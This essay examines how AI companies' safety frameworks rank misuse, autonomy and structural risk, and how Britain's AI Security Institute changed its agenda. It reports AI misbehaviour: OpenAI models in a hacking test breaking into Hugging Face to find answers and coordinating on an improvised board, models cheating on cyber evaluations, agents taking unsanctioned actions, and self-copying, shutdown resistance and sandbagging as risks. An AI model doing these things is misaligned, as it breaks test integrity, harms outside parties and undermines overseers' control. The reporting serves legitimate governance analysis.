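| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks | Misuse |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Misuse |
| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research and misalignment | Mostly autonomy |

Seven of the eleven entries wholly or mostly concern misuse, and none is purely about structural risk. The count is crude, because Anthropic divides weapons into two entries and Google DeepMind merged misalignment with AI research in April 2026. Every company has at least one entry for AI that escapes human control. Anthropic's covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could, for example, tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety.

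Anthropic's safety framework does not list cyberattacks among its risks, even though the company's investigators have publicly pursued state-backed hackers. If former intelligence officers had written the list, they would probably have put hacking near the top.

Two of the three companies have expanded their coverage of autonomy risk since 2023. Anthropic tested for autonomy under its first policy, from September 2023. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it had judged the model to be below the threshold that required one, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). By July, the policy had a separate entry for misaligned AI. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, also covered autonomy, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Its second framework added deceptive alignment,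 in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Anthropic was also hiring more people for counterintelligence over the same period.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its first framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four dangers. In April 2025 the company kept self-improvement on its main list and moved the rest of that category to a list of subjects that need more research. Four of the five entries on that list are forms of autonomy risk, such as models that copy themselves, resist being shut down or deliberately underperform in safety tests. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI says nobody can fully study without classified information.

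### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, a change that Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put in its headline. OpenAI removed it because of the five criteria a danger must meet to be on the main list. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something nobody could have done in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

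A biological weapon easily meets all five criteria. If AI came to do most of a country's clerical work over ten years, the economic damage might well be severe enough. But it would depend on the decisions of thousands of employers, which no test of a model can measure, and governments would have years to respond. Facebook's ranking system, which rewarded posts that started arguments, would have failed to meet them for similar reasons. The criteria therefore exclude most structural risk, regardless of who applies them.

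Criteria like these are defensible because a team deciding whether a model is safe to release needs something it can test beforehand, and a list of every social problem that AI might worsen would give it little guidance. OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", which is close to a definition of structural risk.

OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules against using ChatGPT for political campaigning and through the investigators who look for influence operations. Those investigators can still look for a foreign propaganda unit, but they have nobody to ban if millions of people gradually adopt a chatbot's opinions without anyone having planned it. OpenAI also promised to keep studying how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being. Still, this is the closest any of the three frameworks comes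 to the displacement that critics of police hiring suspect. OpenAI's stated reason was its definition of severe harm, and nothing public connects the decision to a former official.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. The framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which a threat actor exploits a persuasive model to cause large-scale harm. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye would not count, because the company that sells the app is using it as intended.

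Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. In May 2026 the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices match new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Its risk tiers cover cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four subjects that the EU's code of practice singles out. Companies' frameworks have also influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these laws. A danger that the companies left out in 2023 was therefore less likely to enter the statutes.

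### The people behind the frameworks

Researchers have led most of the work on these frameworks. OpenAI's first head of preparedness was Aleksander Madry, a professor of machine learning at MIT. At Anthropic, a "responsible scaling officer" is responsible for the policy. Jared Kaplan took over that job from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, and both are physicists who helped found the company. At Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan, Helen King and Four Flynn wrote the announcement of the September 2025 framework, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Dragan is a robotics researcher who leads alignment work, King works on responsibility, and Flynn is a security engineer who previously worked at Facebook and Uber. None of these people is known for a career in policing or intelligence, though many others must have contributed to the drafts.

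The people who enforce usage rules have more varied backgrounds, and OpenAI's abuse investigators can come from policing. The frameworks treat investigators as one safeguard among several. Anthropic, for example, lists threat intelligence alongside software filters, access controls and rewards for people who report weaknesses as ways to keep weapons knowledge from users who would misuse it.

Machine-learning researchers are probably part of the reason these documents cover autonomy risk. Worrying that a model might fail a test on purpose takes some familiarity with the technology, and the companies included autonomy before any law required it and before any model had caused a serious incident. Selection could also explain this, since people who already feared losing control of AI founded or joined these companies and then hired others who shared the fear.

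But the same researchers put weapons first on all three lists. Their documents are full of terms like "threat actors" and "malicious users", though writing that way doesn't require a police background. If any occupation has influenced the lists, it may be experimental science, because OpenAI's second criterion is that a danger must be measurable. Anthropic, for example, treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning sign in its threshold for automated AI research. If better algorithms and more computing power normally improve AI ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would produce two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. It is hard to imagine a comparable figure for damage to a country's courts or newspapers.

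Government may have had more influence through outside advice than through the former officials companies hire. OpenAI takes advice on which dangers to track from "the U.S. government and its partners", as well as academics and industry groups, and promises to consult national security officials about nuclear risk. A company can receive such advice, like the FBI's leads to Twitter, without employing former government employees.

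The people who write a framework also have limited power over decisions made under it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject them. The board's safety and security committee, which includes Nakasone, oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

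In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added OpenAI's denial a day after first covering the report. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Those three areas make up OpenAI's main list of dangers. The spokesperson did not name anyone responsible for the second list, which includes most of the autonomy risks. The omission may not be significant, because a short statement to a journalist wouldn't necessarily list every role, but those risks are the most likely to be neglected if nobody oversees all the work.

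### Competition as an exception

Structural risk affects the frameworks, even though no company tests for it. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

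That accurately describes a structural risk. In their frameworks, both Anthropic and OpenAI treat competition mainly as a reason to do less. Anthropic responds to the risk by loosening a promise, although it also commits to delaying a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors. Similarly, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the other company.

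OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, see competition more favourably. They write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it "helps prevent a concentration of power". They may be right that five rival companies are less dangerous than one. But the more closely matched the five are, the more each loses by stopping to test a model properly.

Anthropic addresses one form of concentrated power. It recommends that companies whose AI can automate research have controls strict enough to stop even the chief executive from using internal models in ways the company forbids. This is useful, but it treats the question of how much power a company should have as a problem of disloyal insiders. A chief executive who followed every rule could still gain far more influence than most governments have.

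### The case for leaving structural risk to others

Google DeepMind gives the fullest explanation of why a laboratory would set structural risk aside. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2025) sort the dangers of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment. Ordinary engineering practice, such as testing a system thoroughly and releasing it gradually, can deal with many mistakes. Structural risks are a much larger and more varied category, and each may need its own solution. Shah and colleagues also think an AI developer is badly placed to supply these solutions, because the solutions often depend on new norms or institutions.

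Critics object to leaving those subjects out. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, argued in a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, that technical methods alone cannot make AI safe, because the harm depends on the people and institutions that use it. They also objected to letting technologists decide by themselves which risks matter. On this view, an AI system could do exactly what its developer wanted and still put people out of work, weaken public institutions or give a few companies too much power.

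Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made a different complaint in *Mind the Gap* (2024), that the debate about AI and national security focused on whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and to choose targets. All three current frameworks fit that description quite well, since they cover terrorists seeking a pathogen but not armies relying on faulty target lists.

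This criticism applies more directly to former officials than the argument about jobs does. Someone who spent a career in an intelligence agency might recognise the danger of a foreign weapons programme more readily than the danger of their own country's use of AI. But the machine-learning researchers who led the frameworks also left out military use, and a company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon has a commercial reason to leave it out.

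The best reply to Lazar and Nelson is that companies shouldn't be the ones to solve these problems. A government can tax, retrain workers, break up a monopoly or forbid the police from using AI for a particular purpose, and voters can remove it if it does these things badly. Few people would want OpenAI to decide how many clerks a country should employ. Relatedly, Anthropic writes that its policy covers only catastrophic risk and that it studies effects on society elsewhere. That research includes a published index of how people use Claude at work.

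That reply is persuasive about remedies but weaker about evidence. Only the company knows how many of its customers' employees have stopped doing a task, or how often users ask its chatbot whom to vote for. Governments cannot make good policy if companies don't collect these figures or don't share them. The companies also lobby the governments that would have to act. A framework could reasonably require a company to measure such effects and publish the results without requiring it to fix them.

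### A break-in by OpenAI's own models

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an autonomy failure, but OpenAI first described it largely in cybersecurity terms. The company had been testing how well several models could hack, with many of their usual safeguards switched off. The models broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, though no person had told them to.

OpenAI published its first account of the incident on 21 July, under the heading "Security". It called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it was sharing its findings to help defenders (OpenAI, 2026). It mentioned alignment only in the last of five planned actions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also presented the incident as a sign that models were getting better at complex cyber operations.

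By late August the emphasis had changed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned, called the incident a "warning shot" and discussed a possible loss of human control. OpenAI's later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, returned to security, proposing to help "cyber defenders" with lessons from "cybersecurity incidents involving agents", though it also refers to misaligned models.

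There are ordinary reasons why security came first. The models had broken into another company's computers during a hacking test, and Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion as a security incident five days earlier. Anyone managing such a crisis would ask what the intruder had reached before asking why it had broken in. OpenAI doesn't say in any of its accounts who chose the wording, so there is no basis for attributing it to the former intelligence and FBI staff in corporate security.

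OpenAI divided the outside work between two types of expert, the kind of settlement between occupations that Abbott described. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped establish what the models had done inside the networks, while two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour.

### What the security response missed

OpenAI's early response is the best evidence that treating an autonomy failure as a security problem can hide part of the failure. On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, withdrew exposed login details, blocked one route to wider access and rebuilt the service. The rebuild accidentally erased a message board that the agents had improvised to help one another. The hacking tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

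Another team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet in late May. But the leaders who handled the July incident did not realise that the board existed or what it meant, according to OpenAI. They repaired the damage competently, as they would have after an outside attack. Losing the stolen passwords would have forced an outside attacker to start again, but the models still had the same habits and the same impossible tasks.

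Those tasks explain much of what happened. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on the board during the break-in. The models rarely gave up, and training had sometimes rewarded them for similar kinds of cheating. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the marking system required further proof, so the break-in gained them nothing. A few agents recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to join in.

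OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It was not running the software on these tests because it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI does not say that it left the tests unmonitored to save money, but any company racing to release models has a reason to economise on monitoring.

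Security language also helped OpenAI foresee an incident very like this one. In April 2025, it warned in the cybersecurity part of its framework that a model able to work alone for long periods and get past the company's controls could undermine its efforts to manage every other risk. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before it widely uses a model with a high cyber capability rating in-house. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that no other category on the main list triggers such safeguards. OpenAI suggests a wider requirement on its second list, but only as a potential response.

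The arrangement has an obvious gap, since a model could be misaligned and dangerous without being good at hacking. But in August 2026, a cybersecurity threshold did lead to a protection against autonomy risk. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the highest cyber rating. It then began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools for unauthorised or destructive behaviour.

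Many of the practical remedies are the same whether the intruder is a person or an AI model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security staff, concludes that "The AI angle doesn't change the fix" and recommends giving every account as little access as possible and using login details that soon expire. These measures would limit what a rogue model could do, but they would not make the next model less inclined to try. OpenAI found that this inclination matters a great deal. In its later tests, giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer.

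The incident moved OpenAI's priorities further towards autonomy risk than any known change of staff. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and assigned more people to security and alignment. In September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for the evidence of safety that developers should have before they continue training, with a section on investigating misalignment. It also plans to extend the Preparedness Framework. Giving misalignment its own category on the framework's main list would fill the gap that the cyber category now covers.

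On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. They cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of AI evading human control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that companies would have to report a loss of control only if it happened outside "structured testing". The break-in began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

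## Britain's AI Security Institute and its criminal misuse team

AI companies rarely explain publicly why their safety staff study some dangers and not others. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is a useful comparison because a minister changed its agenda openly and had to account for the change to Parliament. In February 2025 he removed "safety" from its name and gave it a team to study criminal uses of AI. Later that year an intelligence official became its director. If people with intelligence backgrounds lead an organisation to do less work on autonomy risk and structural risk, AISI's published work should show it.

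### A minister's decision

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute in November 2023. Its job was to evaluate misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports Sunak's promise that it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme.

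Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's (AISI) new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks AISI would study, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

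Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, so autonomy risk stayed on the agenda.

Kyle was inconsistent about how much had changed. In the press release he said AISI's work "won't change", and in his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". But in the letter he wrote that he had "launched" the criminal misuse team and "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He was directing AISI's work, though its research agenda may have changed little.

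### Who ran the institute

None of AISI's leaders at the time of the renaming is known for a career in policing or intelligence. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, had worked in the prime minister's private office and on the government's Covid strategy (UK government, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led governance work at OpenAI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). The two senior scientists, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

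Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott in the autumn of 2025. His official biography also mentions crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the appointment appeared to cement AISI's focus on national security. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* called it a step away from safety. But Beaumont arrived more than six months after Kyle's announcement, so he can't have caused the change of agenda. The timing is consistent with his having been chosen to suit the new agenda.

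The criminal misuse team had an agenda before anyone was hired to lead it. AISI published the team's methods in May 2025 and was still advertising for a leader in July, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). AISI's *About* page describes staff from industry, universities, non-profits and the national security community, but doesn't mention the police. The team gets its knowledge of policing mainly from partners in the Home Office and law enforcement.

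Those partners may have lobbied Kyle in private, in which case law enforcement influenced the agenda without anyone changing jobs. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) gives a political explanation, arguing that Britain was aligning itself with new American priorities. Both countries had refused to sign an international statement on AI in Paris the week of the renaming.

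Beaumont, an intelligence official, ran the institute for about a year before returning to GCHQ in August 2026. His predecessor and successor both came from the centre of government. His successor, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's AI adviser and had led the setting up of the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) also reports the appointment of Nate Burnikell, former head of safety at the taskforce that became AISI, as chief strategy officer.

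### How the team tests for crime

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes the team's first method. AISI and government partners wrote a set of requests for help with crime. Some were openly criminal, such as asking how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors, and others could have had an innocent purpose. AISI reworded and repeated the requests to make a much larger set, then put them to a range of models. Another AI model graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

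This shows how readily a model complies, but not whether the answer would be useful to a criminal. The early tests also covered only text and single requests, so they would have been poorly suited to assessing romance-baiting scams. AISI planned to compare people using AI with people using only internet search, which would better measure how much AI adds. In early 2026 it published a method for testing how models could assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

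Besides catching suspicious requests, the team planned to test consumer apps built on AI models and examine how design choices affect the risk of crime, according to AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* In December 2025, AISI and the child safety organisation Thorn published a protocol for preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* reports that AISI had also helped to shape a law that lets authorised organisations test whether a model can produce such images. Without that law, a tester who succeeded might have committed an offence.

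By 2026 the team was not very visible. AISI's website did not list criminal misuse among its seven examples of research areas, and none of the eight jobs in *Current openings at AI Security Institute* that October was for the team. The lack of vacancies may only mean that the team was fully staffed, but there is little sign that it came to dominate the institute.

### Published work before and after

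AISI's blog had 97 posts by late October 2026, 25 of them from before the renaming. The table groups them by main subject, based on their titles and summaries.

| Main subject | February 2024 to renaming | Renaming to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse | 0 | 3 |
| Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities | 2 | 11 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 6 |
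| Autonomy, alignment and control | 2 | 18 |
| Effects on society and on users | 2 | 8 |
| Tools, methods, partnerships and general reports | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Since the renaming, AISI has published six times as many posts on autonomy and alignment as on crime. It is fairer to count the first three rows together as misuse and leave out the general posts. On that basis, misuse accounted for three of seven posts before the renaming and 20 of 46 after it, about 43 per cent each time. The share on autonomy rose from 29 to 39 per cent, and the share on effects on society fell from 29 to 17 per cent. Seven early posts are too few to say much about shares, but the growth in the number of posts on autonomy is hard to reconcile with the idea that other work displaced it.

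Blog posts are an imperfect record of what staff do. AISI says its work is too sensitive to publish in full, and it left its biological and chemical research out of the 2025 agenda. Findings about crime may go straight to the Home Office. The institute also grew from 23 technical researchers in early 2024 to more than 100, according to DSIT (2026). It could therefore add a subject without dropping another, which would be harder for a company with a frozen budget.

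Spending by subject would be better evidence, but AISI publishes only a total, £66 million a year. Its largest known commitment to alignment is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. None of the 97 posts announces a comparable fund for research on crime. In February the government also said a second round of the Alignment Project was due to open, but by August AISI's *The Alignment Project* page called a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely". AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

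The months under Beaumont are the most direct test of an intelligence official's influence. From October 2025 to July 2026, AISI published 45 posts, including 12 on autonomy and alignment, nine on cyber capabilities and two on crime. The nine were its first on cyber capabilities since the renaming, and a director from GCHQ might well have favoured the subject. But models were also becoming much better at hacking, and any director would probably have wanted to publish on that. In the spring of 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly at simulated attacks with many steps, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one from start to finish.

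The cyber tests also produced some of AISI's most important findings on autonomy, which it would have missed if it had avoided hacking tests as police work. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Later, during a routine cyber test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI put the agents' behaviour in the title of its first report, which OpenAI had not done after the Hugging Face break-in, though AISI had OpenAI's experience to learn from. In October AISI examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

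By the end of 2026, AISI's most prominent warning was about loss of control. In a letter to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also thought AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. On 30 November, Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G-20 agreement on AI. He also told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

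### The objection to "security"

Critics of the renaming mostly worried about other harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, told The Independent that a narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, adds that the change left people affected by such harms with less opportunity to challenge the institute's work.

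The growth in alignment research does not address these critics' concerns. A benefits system that wrongly accuses poor families of fraud may involve neither a criminal nor a model escaping control, so it can fall outside both misuse and autonomy risk. None of the 72 later posts has bias as its stated subject, but none of the 25 earlier ones does either, which supports Kyle's claim that the institute had never concentrated on it. Kyle abandoned mainly Sunak's promise to study bias, and it is unclear whether the department's other programmes have made up for it.

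AISI continued its other work on society after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Two months later, it awarded 20 grants for research on systemic safety. It went on to study whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, when they flatter users and how much they raise productivity at work. Misinformation was one of the two social harms Sunak had named. These subjects are closer to structural risk than anything on the main lists in the AI companies' safety frameworks.

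Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had criticised the focus on weapons in the debate over AI and national security. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, she raised a different concern, that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. AISI depends on companies for early access to their models and has taken OpenAI's money for its alignment fund, so her concern applies to its work on autonomy as well as defence.

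The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" without adding "security". The two bodies still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The renamed centre shares AISI's interest in cyber capabilities, but the similar timing of the name changes is not enough to show that its whole agenda changed in the same way.

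### What reaches the companies

Through AISI, companies can adopt law enforcement's priorities without hiring a former officer. The criminal misuse team develops scenarios with the Home Office and police, uses them to test models, and tells developers which criminal requests their models should have refused. A developer that acts on this advice changes its product partly in response to what British officials consider serious crime. The FBI's leads had a similar effect on Twitter.

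Concerns about autonomy reach companies in the same way. AISI has tested several Claude models for misalignment, including an early version of one that Anthropic had not yet released. It has also tried to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use on their own models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models' release, and says that national safety institutes and independent evaluators elsewhere use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. It is unclear how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed, or would have found by themselves.

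AISI cannot make a company share a model or delay its release. A company can therefore ignore AISI's priorities, though it cannot ignore a warrant or Britain's list of priority offences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and that AISI regained access only after 17 days.

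AISI's best-known recruits came from AI companies, not police forces, which may help explain why alignment remained a priority under a director from GCHQ. People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI but never ran AISI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of a public research agency. The chair of the House of Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).
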